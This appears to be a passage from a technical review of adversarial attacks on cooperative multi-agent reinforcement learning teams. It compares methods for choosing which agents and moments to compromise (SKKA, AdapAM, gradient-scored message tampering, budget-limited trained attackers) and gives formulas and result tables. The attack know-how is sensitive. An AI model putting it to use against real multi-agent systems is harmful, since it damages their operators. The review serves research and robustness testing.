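Li and colleagues work with teams of 50 to 400 agents. Agents in teams this large usually learn by a mean-field method, in which each one responds to its own surroundings and the average behaviour of the others instead of tracking every teammate. The attacker can watch recordings of normal play and see each agent's starting position and the total reward, but can't read the agents' networks.

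Their main idea is to replace the inner learning problem with a prediction. They train a value function $V^i(s, \mu, \epsilon^i, \xi)$ to estimate how much reward agent $i$ can expect, given its own state $s$, the distribution $\mu$ of the whole team, and two numbers that describe the attack. The number $\epsilon^i$ is the degree to which the attacker controls agent $i$, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully controlled), and $\xi$ is the average of $\epsilon^i$ over the team. If the attacker fully controls 16 of 64 agents and leaves the rest untouched, $\xi$ is 0.25.

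At each step, the agent's expected value is a sum over its own possible actions and the team's average action, with each Q-value weighted by the probability of that combination. An attack shifts the agent's own action probabilities from $\pi$ to $\pi + \Delta\pi$ and the team's average from $\nu$ to $\nu + \Delta\nu$. Multiplying out gives

$$(\pi + \Delta\pi)(\nu + \Delta\nu) = \pi\nu + \Delta\pi\,\nu + \pi\,\Delta\nu + \Delta\pi\,\Delta\nu$$

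The term $\pi\nu$ gives the ordinary value with no attack. Each other term can lower the value only by a limited amount, namely the size of the shift multiplied by the size of the Q-values. The shift in the agent's own behaviour is at most $\epsilon^i$ and the shift in the team's average is at most about $\xi$ (leaving out a constant), so the worst case is

$$V^i \;\leftarrow\; \underbrace{\mathcal{B}^{\pi_\beta} V^i}_{\text{normal play}} \;-\; (\epsilon^i + \xi + \epsilon^i \xi)\,\lVert Q^i \rVert$$

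The first part is the usual update for a value function, the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state when every agent acts as trained. The second part, the penalty, adds the agent's own compromise, the compromised share of the team, and the product of the two, which accounts for a compromised agent acting among other compromised agents. This sum is multiplied by $\lVert Q^i \rVert$, a single number for the size of the agent's Q-values. With 16 of 64 agents compromised, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 for a compromised agent and 0.25 for an uncompromised one.

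Fitting this function takes 100 recorded episodes of normal play and about an hour of computation, and the attacker can reuse it for sets of any size. The attacker builds a set one agent at a time, scoring each candidate by how far the team's average value falls when that agent is added. The greedy selector adds the agent that causes the largest fall in each round, which takes less than a second. The learned selector uses reinforcement learning to pick the sequence with the largest total fall. The attacker trains a real adversarial policy only once, after choosing the set.

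The formula ignores how the effect of compromising one agent depends on which others are compromised, which is what made the problem hard. The share $\xi$ depends on how many agents the attacker controls but not which ones, so adding any agent raises it by the same amount. Candidates therefore differ only in their own penalties, and under the formula an attacker could find the best set of $k$ agents by sorting them by penalty and taking the top $k$. If the individual scores in the earlier example were right, this method would include A and miss the best pair.

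Li and colleagues say their decomposition preserves the optimal solution, but the derivation holds the Q-values fixed at what they are in normal play. That assumption removes the overlaps between agents, and under it the greedy and learned selectors should choose nearly the same agents. Differences in their results therefore probably come from errors in the trained networks and luck in training the final attacker. Li and colleagues instead attribute them to the learned selector capturing how compromised agents work together.

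### How well the predictions work

Despite the simplification, the predictions correlated strongly with the results when Li and colleagues trained real attackers. The correlation was 0.97 in Battle, where two armies of equal size fight on a grid, and 0.91 in Taxi, where cabs spread out to meet demand across a city. If the sets of compromised agents they compared had different sizes, some of that agreement could come from size alone, since the number of compromised agents has a large effect on reward.

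A more direct test fixes the number of compromised agents and compares ways of choosing them. Li and colleagues did this for 18 combinations of task, team size and number compromised, with five runs each. They included a rule-based flock whose members steer to match their neighbours. The five rival methods were

- random choice;
- the agents with the most connections, counting two agents as connected if they can see each other;
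- RTCA;
- a two-level learner that is rewarded only after it has picked a whole set and trained an attacker for it;
- PIANO, a method designed for finding influential people in social networks.

In 17 of the 18 cases, each of their two selectors beat all five rivals. The table shows the team's reward in six of the 18, where a lower reward means a more damaging choice of agents. Rewards can be compared only within a row, because rewards in Taxi rise when more cabs are compromised.

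| Task | Team | Compromised | Random | Most connected | Best of the five rivals | Greedy selector | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 64 | 16 | 97 | 94 | 81 | 72 | 78 |
| Battle | 144 | 18 | 731 | 693 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Battle | 144 | 36 | 250 | 141 | 131 | 86 | 86 |
| Taxi | 50 | 16 | 110 | 79 | 79 | 55 | 65 |
| Taxi | 100 | 16 | 172 | 141 | 141 | 154 | 187 |
| Taxi | 100 | 36 | 884 | 868 | 794 | 770 | 652 |

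The one loss was Taxi with 16 of 100 cabs compromised, where RTCA and the most-connected rule both did better and the learned selector did worse than random choice. Many rows are weak evidence on their own. In the first row, for instance, the greedy selector's result varied by about 20 points between runs, more than its 9-point lead over the best rival. Winning 17 of 18 rows is much harder to attribute to luck.

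The learned selector beat the greedy one in 10 of the 18 cases. The largest gap came in Battle with 32 of the 64 agents compromised, where the learned selector's reward was −930 and the other methods' rewards were between −153 and −214. The −930 figure looks like an outlier or a misprint.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers with partial control, whose policy supplies only part of each compromised agent's behaviour. The learned selector still outperformed the rival methods. The greedy selector usually did too, but in Battle, with half of 144 agents compromised at 30% control, it did worse than three of them, including the rule that picks the most-connected agents.

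The greedy method saves computation only when its value function is reused. In Battle with 16 of 64 agents compromised, it took 1.4 hours plus an hour to fit the value function, while RTCA took 2.2 hours. The two methods therefore take about the same time for a single set. The value function saves time when an attacker, or a defender testing a system, wants to examine many sets.

### What makes an agent critical

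The value function also gives each agent a score at the start of an episode, which Li and colleagues plotted on a map. In Battle, the 64 agents begin in an eight-by-eight square, and those on the side facing the enemy score highest. They fight more and earn more of the reward, so the team loses more when they are compromised. In Taxi, the highest scores are near the centre, where most ride requests appear. Chen and Wang found similar patterns on other tasks with their importance ranking. With 27 Marines against 30, the critical agents were those on the flanks, who spread out to half-surround the enemy. In a football simulator, the most important agent was first the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive the pass, and then the one about to shoot. On a mixed team such as 1c3s5z, the lone Colossus is an obvious candidate too.

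Choosing the best-connected agents, an idea from network science, did poorly in Battle because the agents who can see the most teammates are in the middle of the crowd, sheltered from the fighting. It did better in Taxi, where it beat random choice in all six cases, probably because cabs see the most other cabs in the city centre, which is also where the fares are. Connections seem to be a useful guide only when the best-connected agents are also in the places where the team earns its reward.

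Li and colleagues also mapped how one compromised agent affects its teammates. The map shows which teammates suffer most when one agent is compromised, but it would be the same wherever that agent stood. This is because the value function's only information about the rest of the attack is the compromised share, here one agent out of the team. The value function therefore can't support their explanations of the patterns, which are that the compromised agent misleads allies in its row in Battle and blocks cabs on their way to the centre in Taxi.

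The chosen set stays fixed and the attacker controls its members at every step of the episode, so these attacks are sparse in agents but dense in time. Compromising 16 of 64 agents uses 25% of all agent-steps, however well the attacker chooses them. The smallest share Li and colleagues tested was 4%, for four cabs out of 100. A set chosen from the opening positions also can't change as the battle moves, and a soldier who starts at the front may be nowhere near it 200 steps later. RTCA and Pham and colleagues' method choose again at every step, but they may need access to every agent on the team to do so. They also attack at every step, even when no agent is worth attacking.

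## How can an attacker choose the agent and the moment together?

The most important agent often changes during an episode, as it did with each pass in Chen and colleagues' football example. An attacker who compromises the eventual shooter from the start uses most of the attack budget while that player is far from the ball. An attacker who knows only that the tenth step is critical still has to work out who has the ball then.

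### Why two separate choices can miss the best attack

The invented example below shows how choosing the agent and the moment one after the other can go wrong. Each entry is the reward the team would lose if the attacker struck only that agent, and only at that moment.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Agent B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Agent C | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
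| Total | 12 | 11 | 9 | |

With a single strike, the attacker does the most damage to the team, 9, by hitting B at moment 2. An attacker who picks the agent first, by testing a dense attack on each, misses this strike. If damage simply adds up, A looks best with a total of 14, but a strike at A's best moment does only 6. Picking the moment first, by testing an attack on the whole team at each moment, leads to moment 1, where the best single strike also does 6. Both orders fail because the totals include damage from strikes the attacker won't make.

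Chen and colleagues adapted StateMask, a method that learns which moments matter to a single agent, to rank the agents in a team at each step. They ran it separately for each agent, treating the teammates as part of the environment, and ranked the agents by their scores. They then added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. In the football counterattack task, this reduced the team's reward by 3.45 points, compared with 4.45 when they used a ranking learned for all the agents together. On the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, the reductions were 0.25 and 0.68. They attribute the difference to StateMask being built to compare one agent's moments with each other, which makes its scores a poor way to compare different agents at the same moment.

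Choosing the agent and the moment together makes the search much larger. With 4 strikes in a 40-step episode, there are 91,390 possible sets of steps. For a team of eight agents, that becomes 731,120 options if all four strikes must hit the same agent, and about 374 million if each strike can hit any agent. Later strikes can also depend on earlier ones. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a learned planner picks the moment, and the attack hits a random agent and then the teammates who react most to the first strike.

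Three recent attacks reduce the search in different ways. SKKA looks ahead to the end of the episode but picks the moment before the agent. AdapAM also learns to plan ahead and can switch agents at every step, but it does not choose when to attack. Standen and colleagues' attack on messages picks the agent and the moment together, using one score based only on the current step.

### SKKA: searching a predicted battle

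Yang, Miao and colleagues, in *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their attack the Search for Key steps and Key agents Attack, or SKKA. It is an action attack on a trained team, and it replaces a learned attacker with a search inside a learned model of the game. On StarCraft maps it works as follows:

1. A small neural network learns from 10,000 recorded battles to predict the next state from the current state and everyone's actions.
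2. The attacker uses this network to play out a whole battle without interference, and scores the result as surviving friendly units minus surviving enemies.
3. The attacker replays the predicted battle once for each possible starting step. In each replay, every agent takes its lowest-valued action for $m$ steps in a row and otherwise plays normally. The attacker keeps the starting step that changes the final score most.
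4. Inside that window, the attacker replays the battle once per agent, with only that agent misbehaving, and ranks the agents by the damage. If two agents tie, the one whose replay lasts longer ranks higher.
5. In the real game, the attacker forces the top $k$ agents to take their lowest-valued actions during the chosen window.

Like Sun and colleagues' look-ahead search, SKKA needs a prediction model and a hand-written measure of success. Unlike the search, it follows each attack to the end of the episode, so it does not miss harm that appears only later. It also needs no threshold, because the attacker sets $m$ and $k$ directly.

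On 2s3z, the QMIX team won about 98% of its battles without an attack. For a five-step attack window, the search found the best start at step 12 of a battle that lasts about 50 steps. Yang and colleagues then attacked all five agents at once, over 100 battles for each window length. The team won 91% of battles with one attacked step, 74% with two, 56% with three, 13% with five and none with seven.

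Those figures come from attacks that are sparse only in time, since every agent is attacked. The table shows the results when Yang and colleagues kept the same window but attacked fewer agents. They compared SKKA with the gap rule, which they averaged over the agents and capped at a fixed number of steps.

| Map | Attack | Attacked steps | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
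| 2s3z (5 agents) | SKKA | 7 | 61% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | Gap rule | 13 | 78% | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| 3m (3 agents) | SKKA | 4 | 27% | 2% | | 0% |
| 3m (3 agents) | Gap rule | 12 | 8% | 2% | | 0% |

The entries are the team's win rates. On 2s3z, SKKA did more damage than the gap rule with about half as many steps. On 3m, it matched the gap rule with a third of the steps when two or three Marines were compromised. With one compromised Marine, it did less damage but also used only a third as many steps.

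On 25m, SKKA's search was barely better than the gap rule. When all 25 Marines misbehaved for three steps, the team won no battles under either method. With five Marines compromised for ten steps, the team won 3% of its battles under SKKA and 5% under the gap rule. Opening volleys probably decide a battle between two large groups of identical soldiers, which would make the critical moment easy to find by any method.

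One of SKKA's assumptions is that the best window for attacking the whole team is also the best window for attacking one or two agents. The invented example above shows how this can fail, and Yang and colleagues don't search again after reducing the number of agents. Searching for the window first and then the agents also saves little on small maps. On 2s3z, this takes about 50 + 5 = 55 predicted battles, compared with about 250 for trying every agent with every window and about 500 for trying every pair of agents with every window. The prediction network is small, so the fuller search would take little compute. The two-stage search makes sense on 25m, where each of the 53,130 sets of five agents has about 30 possible windows.

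The second assumption is that the attacked steps should be consecutive. A comparison with Hu and Zhang's learned attackers suggests this weakens the attack. On 3m, their attacker and a rival that learned only the timing both cut the win rate to zero with about four strikes on a single Marine. SKKA also struck a single Marine four times, but in one block, and the team still won 27% of its battles. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained separate QMIX teams. But Yang and colleagues' team seems to have been easier to beat: under the gap rule, it won 8% of battles after 12 strikes on one Marine, while Hu and Zhang's team won 27% after nearly 16. The single block is therefore a likely reason for SKKA's weaker result, along with its ranking of Marines by one predicted battle.

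That ranking is coarse. On 2s3z the five agents' predicted final scores were −1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so only one agent could make the team lose the predicted battle by misbehaving alone. Only battle length separated the two agents tied at 2. SKKA also ranks agents individually, so, as described in the last section, the two most damaging agents may not be the most damaging pair.

The third assumption is that the critical moment comes at about the same step in every battle. Yang and colleagues report one search for 2s3z, which chose step 12, and the same step then worked across battles. This works because a StarCraft map starts from nearly the same position every time, so the armies meet at about the same step. In a task with varied starting conditions, the attacker would have to repeat the search for each episode and predict the whole episode from its opening state.

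The predictions may also be unreliable in the battles the search depends on, where five soldiers suddenly do the worst thing they can. When Yang and colleagues replaced the real game with the prediction network, the simulated team won 92% of 100 battles, close to its real rate. However, both the recordings and this test came from a trained team playing normally, so neither covers such battles. The predictions were evidently good enough to find a damaging window, but it may not have been the most damaging one.

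The second test makes that doubt more concrete. Three agents move around a plane and try to cover three landmarks within 25 steps, and an attack reverses the compromised agents' movements for 10 steps. With all three agents compromised, SKKA lowered the average reward from −1.51 to −1.96, while attacking the last 10 steps lowered it to −1.90. With one agent compromised, attacking the last 10 steps did slightly more harm, lowering the reward to −1.71 compared with −1.68 for SKKA. SKKA still left the agents further from their landmarks at the end, which is the distance it tries to maximise. An attacker who optimises a proxy for the reward may therefore reduce the reward less than a simpler method would.

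Yang and colleagues defend SKKA mainly on the grounds that it needs less computation than reinforcement learning. They calculate that the number of possible attack policies in reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of the episode, but a learning algorithm samples only a tiny fraction of those policies. SKKA still takes much less computation than training an attacker. On 2s3z, the whole search takes about 2,800 one-step predictions, plus the recorded battles. However, SKKA needs white-box access to every agent, because the attacker must know how all of them would act in states that never occurred, as well as their lowest-valued actions. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

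### AdapAM: choosing an agent at every step

Chen and colleagues built AdapAM, the attack from the last section whose learned selector beat an evolutionary search on the eight-Marine map. The attacker interferes with one agent per step and can pick a different one each time.

One network takes the state of the whole game and picks an agent, and a second takes the state and that pick and chooses a harmful action for the agent. Splitting the decision leaves fewer options to compare. On 8m, a single network would have to compare up to 112 combinations of Marine and action, while the two networks choose among 8 Marines and then up to 14 actions. Both networks learn by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that adds a small bonus for varied choices so that the learner doesn't settle too early. Their reward is the negative of the team's reward. Because training takes later steps into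 account, the attacker can learn to choose actions whose damage comes much later.

AdapAM is an observation attack, so the attacker must still find a false observation that makes the chosen agent take the chosen action. A white-box attacker could calculate one from the agent's own network. Chen and colleagues' attacker cannot read that network, so they train a copy of each agent by imitation. The copy tries to act as the agent would on the same observations, a second network tries to tell the copy's choices from the agent's, and each improves by trying to beat the other. The attacker then searches for a false observation $\tilde{o}$, close to the true one $o$, that minimises

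$$\lVert o - \tilde{o} \rVert + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \tilde{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o}),\; 0\Big)$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the harmful action and $Z$ is the copy's score for each action. The second term measures how far the harmful action is from being the copy's favourite. Once it becomes the favourite, this term is zero and the search only has to make the disturbance smaller.

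Chen and colleagues write that this way of building false inputs succeeds 100% of the time, but that figure applies to a white-box setting, where the attacker calculates the disturbance on the network under attack. AdapAM calculates it on a copy of that network, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the real agent then took the intended action.

The table gives the team's win rate on four StarCraft maps when each attack acts at every step. Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with two attacks on a fixed agent, the 2020 attack on observations and adversarial minority influence, in which the attacker takes over the agent's actions. They also compared it with random noise on every agent's observations and with AMCA, which selects agents by evolutionary search.

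| Map | Agents | No attack | Fixed agent, observations altered | Fixed agent, actions controlled | AMCA | Noise on every agent | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 43% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 47% | 39% | 31% | 23% | 28% |

AdapAM beat both fixed-agent attacks on all four maps, although one of them set the agent's actions directly, which is easier. On the two large maps, adding noise to every agent did slightly more damage, but it disturbed 24 or 27 agents while AdapAM disturbed one. Compromising one agent at a time cut a 27-Marine team's win rate from 94% to 28%. These Marines face 30 enemies and win only by positioning themselves well, so they have little margin for sabotage.

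The results don't show how much of AdapAM's advantage comes from switching agents, because the attacks it beat also differ from it in how they pick harmful actions and build false observations. Restricting AdapAM to a single agent would separate these effects, but Chen and colleagues don't include that test. Their football results also suggest that switching can matter less than the passing example implies. In the counterattack task, the team won only 5% and 6% of games under the two attacks on a fixed player, so AdapAM's 0% was a small improvement. In a smaller task with three attacking players, the team won 16% and 21% under the fixed-player attacks and again 0% under AdapAM.

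The comparison with AMCA comes closest to testing whether planning ahead helps the attacker. AMCA's own paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), defines critical agents as ones that change over time. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, credits AMCA with the move from fixed to changing targets. Chen and colleagues, however, describe AMCA as selecting agents without regard to the current state of the game. If AMCA's paper and the survey are right, both AMCA and AdapAM can switch agents, and AdapAM's advantage comes from learning which choices help the attack later. That advantage was large on 8m and small with 27 Marines.

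AdapAM attacks few agents but does so at every step. Chen and colleagues also tested all five attacks at only 50%, 40%, 30% and 15% of steps. They report that AdapAM almost always did the most damage at these rates, although noise on every agent again did more on the two large maps. They plot only the reward lost, which is a poor guide to win rates in StarCraft, so these runs don't show how many battles the team still won when attacked at 15% of steps.

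In the runs at lower rates, AdapAM also doesn't learn when to attack. Its networks output an agent and an action at every step and have no option to wait, so something else has to determine which 15% of steps it attacks, and Chen and colleagues give only the percentage. An attacker trained to strike at every step also learns the wrong plan for a small budget, because it values each strike as if it could strike again at the next step. The gap rule makes the opposite mistake and values each strike as if no others would follow. Adding a "wait" option and a penalty for each strike, as Hu and Zhang did for a fixed agent, would let one learner choose the agent, the action and the moment.

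Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the attacker never reads the agents' networks, but the attack needs other kinds of access. The selecting networks take the full game state as input, which no agent can see during play. The attacker must also practise against the real team for many episodes while fully controlling the compromised agent's actions. Because the target can change at every step, the attacker may need access to all eight Marines on 8m. Chen and colleagues don't report how many different agents AdapAM used in a typical episode.

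The imitation copies require recordings of what the agents saw and how they acted. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how an attacker might do without the recorded actions, by trying to make teammates see the world differently. In StarCraft, for instance, Marines who each see a different enemy as the weakest can't focus their fire. An attacker who only wants disagreement doesn't need to know which action each false observation will produce. This approach is a less natural fit for attacks on very few agents, because it requires altering what several agents see, or at least making one agent's view differ from the rest.

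### Scoring messages, agents and moments at once

Standen and colleagues use a single score, with no training, to choose which messages, agents and moments to attack. At each step, their white-box attacker decides whether to attack, which agent's incoming messages to tamper with, and which of those messages to change.

The score comes from a gradient, which measures how much a small change in an input would change some output. Standen and colleagues first define a quantity $L$ that grows as the agent's choice gets worse. For the message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, written $m_{ij}$, the score is the sum of the sizes of the gradients over the numbers in the message:

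$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

A high score means that a small change to the message could push the agent a long way towards a bad action. The attacker adds up the scores of each agent's $k$ highest-scoring messages, picks the agent with the largest sum, and attacks if that sum exceeds a threshold. A gradient method then finds a change to that agent's $k$ messages, up to a fixed size, that increases $L$ as much as possible.

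The definition of $L$ matters a great deal because the usual choice, the untargeted loss, only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, and the action it takes instead may be nearly as good. Standen and colleagues propose two replacements. Their maximum loss pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Their weighted loss pushes it towards every worse action in proportion to how much worse each one is, which does less harm than the maximum loss aims for but is more likely to change the action.

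With only two actions, it is possible to work out how the loss affects timing. Let $p$ be the probability that softmax gives to the preferred action, and $d$ the difference between the two Q-values. The untargeted loss is $-\log p$, and the weighted loss becomes $\log(1-p)$. Their gradients have sizes

$$(1-p)\,\lvert \nabla d \rvert \quad \text{and} \quad p\,\lvert \nabla d \rvert$$

respectively. If the Q-values differ by 4, $p$ is 0.98, so the factor in front is 0.02 for the untargeted loss and 0.98 for the weighted loss. If the agent is indifferent, both factors are 0.5. The untargeted loss therefore gives its highest scores to moments when the agent hardly cares what it does, because those are the moments when its choice is easiest to change. The weighted loss favours moments when the agent has a strong preference and its messages have a strong influence on that preference.

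In Standen and colleagues' traffic experiment, up to 20 cars cross four intersections, and each car can only stop or go. The cars see a short distance and share their observations as messages. Two cars that enter the same square collide, which lowers the reward by 10 points. When the attacker struck at about a quarter of the steps, attacking with the weighted loss lowered the team's reward from −28 to −170. The untargeted loss, with messages scored the same way, lowered it only to −31.

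The same experiment shows the difference between changing an agent's action and doing harm. Standen and colleagues compared their method with six existing timing rules, each calculated from an agent's Q-values. They extended these rules to choose the agent too, by attacking whichever agent scored highest. The table shows five ways of choosing the car and the moment, each attacking at about a quarter of the steps.

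| How the attacker chose the car and the moment | Strikes that changed the car's action | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.14 |
| Skew of the car's Q-values | 100% | 0.15 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | 100% | 0.17 |
| Highest Q-value | 100% | 3.75 |
| Gap between highest and lowest Q-value | 96% | 8.08 |
| Gradient score with the weighted loss | 99% | 13.55 |

The first four rules alter messages in the same way, and each car has only one wrong action to take. Yet the rules cause anywhere from zero to about eight extra collisions, so nearly all of that difference comes from which car they attack and when. Despite its faults, the gap rule did far better than the other rules here, and the gradient score improved on it by about two-thirds.

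More strikes did not always cause more collisions. With the gradient score, the attacker caused 17 collisions when it struck at half the steps and 15 when it struck at three-quarters of them. With the gap rule, it caused 22 at three-quarters. Some of the additional strikes probably stopped cars that would otherwise have crashed. The gradient score can't account for this because it measures only how bad an action looks at the current step.

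Standen and colleagues tested their method in 30 scenarios, combining five environments, two kinds of communication and three attack rates (25%, 50% and 75% of steps). They report that it had the largest impact in half of the scenarios, where it beat the existing rules by 42% on average. The gains were generally larger in complex environments, at high attack rates and against teams that shared raw observations. Even the lowest rate, which matches the budget of the single-agent attacks of 2017, covers a quarter of the steps, so these results provide little evidence about attacks on a handful of steps.

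Choosing which messages to change mattered less than the loss. Ranking messages by the score matched or beat picking them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios, but the difference was often very small. On the large traffic map at the lowest attack rate, the reward was −164 with random picking and −170 with ranking. The clearest gains came in a game in which three predators chase six prey and can move diagonally. At the highest attack rate in that game, the reward was 20.8 with random picking and 17.1 with ranking, compared with 35.6 with no attack.

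In the navigation game, where three agents have to find and reach one location, light attacks made the team perform better. Teams that shared observations earned 1.56 without an attack and about 1.98 when the gradient attack hit a quarter of the steps. The attack did serious damage only at three-quarters of the steps, when it cut the reward to 0.48. If the Q-values were accurate, switching to an action with a lower Q-value could never help. Standen and colleagues conclude that their assumption of well-trained agents didn't hold. Every method that uses the agents' Q-values to identify harmful actions has this weakness, including SKKA and the gap rule.

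The attack was weakest against teams trained with RIAL, a method in which each agent learns to send one of four possible messages at each step. On the large traffic map, the gradient attack changed the car's action in at most 2% of its strikes and hardly affected the number of collisions. The simple ratio rule did better there, lowering the reward from −26 to −33 at the highest rate. In the diagonal predator game, the gradient attack with the maximum loss lowered the reward most, from 35.5 to 29.7, but the predators caught just as many prey and lost points mainly through more failed attempts.

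Setting the threshold was also harder than Standen and colleagues expected. They chose thresholds from episodes without attacks, but each strike changes what happens next and therefore the scores at later steps. As a result, the share of steps attacked differed from the intended rate, and they had to group the results into bands around 25%, 50% and 75%. An attacker strictly limited to, say, four strikes would need another way to stay within that limit.

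These teams were also undefended, and a simple filter might block much of the attack on RIAL. RIAL's messages are pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two different messages are at least 2 apart, while the attacker could move a message by at most 1. Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any altered message with the nearest valid one, which here would almost always be the original. The attacker would then have to substitute one valid message for another, which is a much more visible change.

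## How few steps and agents have been enough?

In published experiments on StarCraft teams, changing about four actions by a single agent was enough to make a team that won nearly every battle win none. Hu and Zhang reported this in 2022, in the first study to limit both the number of agents attacked and the number of time steps. The result does not hold on every map or for every agent, and in some cases a larger attack budget did far less damage.

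### How Hu and Zhang trained their attacker

Hu and Zhang first trained a team with QMIX in the usual way and froze it. They then ran QMIX a second time, with only the compromised agents as learners. In each practice battle:

1. The frozen networks give the action that every agent would normally take.
2. A second set of networks, one per compromised agent, picks actions for those agents, now and then at random so that the attacker explores.
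3. The remaining teammates act as trained, and the game returns a team reward $r$.
4. The attacker records its own reward, $-r$ minus the penalty $\lambda$ for each changed action.
5. QMIX updates the attacker's networks with the help of the full game state.

Unlike AdapAM's attacker, this one needs the full state only during training. During the attack, each compromised agent acts on its own observations, so five compromised Marines have to coordinate their sabotage without a central controller, just as the team coordinates its play.

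The algorithm takes the agents' own networks as an input, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* classifies the attack as white-box. An attacker could probably carry it out with less access, since the penalty depends only on which action each compromised agent was about to take.

Hu and Zhang chose which agents to compromise without searching for the best ones. On maps where all the units are alike, they picked one arbitrarily, and on mixed maps they tried units of different types. They also avoided the hardest maps, reasoning that a harder map makes the attacker's job easier. Both choices probably make their attack budgets larger than a determined attacker would need.

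### One agent and about four steps

On 3m, the QMIX team won 97.2% of its battles without an attack and none when the attacker changed one Marine's actions at 4.3 of about 23 steps. On 1c3s5z, changing the Colossus's actions at 4.1 of 44 steps cut the win rate from 99.5% to zero. Raising the penalty reduced the number of attacked steps to about 3.5, and the team still won only 0.3% of its battles. On 8m, changing one Marine's actions at between 5 and 7 of about 27 steps cut the win rate from 87.9% to 0.2% or less.

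These budgets were enough only because the attacker used them well. Hu and Zhang also forced the same agents to take their lowest-valued actions, either at random moments or at moments picked by the gap rule. The table gives the team's win rate, with the share of steps attacked in brackets.

| Map and compromised agents | Random moments | Gap rule | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, one Marine | 49% (20%) | 27% (40%) | 0% (18%) |
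| 8m, one Marine | 34% (25%) | 24% (25%) | under 1% (19–26%) |
| 1c3s5z, the Colossus | 95% (10%) | 46% (9%) | 0% (9%) |
| 2s3z, one Stalker | 91% (10%) | 51% (22%) | under 1% (10%) |
| 25m, five Marines | 89% (7% each) | 43% (9–14% each) | 16–19% (6–7% each) |

Having the Colossus make its worst-looking move at a randomly chosen tenth of all steps barely hurt the team's performance, but the team lost every battle when the same number of steps were chosen well.

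Choosing the right harmful action helped too, though not in every case. On 8m, as on 3m, an attacker that learned only when to strike did as well as the full method. Against the Stalker on 2s3z, the timing-only attacker used 33 strikes and the team still won 22% of its battles, while the full method used 11 strikes and the team won less than 1%.

The main exception among the small maps is 3s_vs_4z, where three Stalkers face four Zealots. The attacker again controlled a third of the team and changed 9 to 16 actions in battles of about 168 steps, but the win rate fell only from 90.8% to between 56% and 60%. Doubling the number of strikes lowered the win rate to between 46% and 49%. Stalkers win this kind of battle by retreating while they shoot, so each may depend less on its teammates than a Marine on 3m does.

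The weakness is not limited to QMIX. Hu and Zhang attacked the Colossus in teams trained with value decomposition networks and with QTRAN, another method of combining Q-values. With about five changed actions, the team trained with value decomposition networks won 4% of its battles, and with about four, the QTRAN team won none. On 25m, with three compromised Marines and 10 or 11 changed actions in total, a QMIX team still won about 44% of its battles, while the team trained with value decomposition networks won 11% to 14%.

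### Steps and agents do not trade evenly

The share of agent-steps an attacker changes is a poor measure of an attack, because the effect of a changed action depends on where the attacker makes it. On 25m, an attacker controlling one Marine changed its actions at 30 of 47 steps, or 2.6% of the team's agent-steps, and the team still won 69% of its battles. An attacker controlling five Marines changed about four of each Marine's actions over 59 steps, 19 in total or 1.3% of agent-steps, and the team won 16%. The second attack changed half the share of agent-steps but lowered the win rate nearly three times as much from its normal 98.4%.

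Letting the attacker change more of the single Marine's actions did not help. When Hu and Zhang cut the penalty tenfold, the attacker changed between 45 and 52 actions, but the win rate stayed between 66% and 74%. When they forced the lowest-valued action at every step, the win rate was 72%. If one Marine contributes nothing, the other 24 can usually still beat 25 enemies, so the attacker can do further harm only if that Marine can actively get in his teammates' way. Five Marines who each fail for four steps probably do more harm because they can all fail during the opening volleys, when the two armies are still even.

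SKKA produced the same pattern on this map with a different QMIX team. The team won 64% of its battles when Yang and colleagues compromised one Marine for 20 steps, 3% when they compromised five Marines for 10 steps each, and none when they compromised ten Marines for 4 steps each. The ten-Marine attack used fewer agent-steps than the five-Marine attack (40 versus 50).

Attacking more agents is not always better, however. On 1c3s5z, the Colossus is worth more to the team than a Stalker and a Zealot combined. Hu and Zhang also attacked those two smaller units together, changing about 16 actions of one and 14 of the other in battles of 106 steps. These changes affected 3.1% of agent-steps, three times the share used against the Colossus, but the team still won 48% of its battles. Even with more than 50 changes to each unit, about 15% of all agent-steps, the team won between 25% and 30%.

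With the same penalty, the attacker cut the win rate by 16 points using the Stalker alone and by 7 using the Zealot alone, but by 51 using both, more than the two separate drops combined. Each unit's failure probably matters more when the other can't make up for it.

On 8m, with two Marines compromised and a high penalty, the attacker changed about three actions in total (1.4% of agent-steps), and the team's win rate fell from 88% to 21%.

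### The budgets in common units

The next table compares the three main StarCraft attacks. "Distinct agents" is the number of agents the attacker must be able to reach during an episode. Where Hu and Zhang compromised several agents, the share of steps is per agent, because the agents need not fail at the same moments. All shares are relative to the length of the attacked battles.

| Attack | Map | Agents per step | Distinct agents | Share of steps | Agent-step share | Win rate left | Type and knowledge |
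|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 3m | 1 | 1 | 18% | 6.1% | 0% | Actions, white-box |
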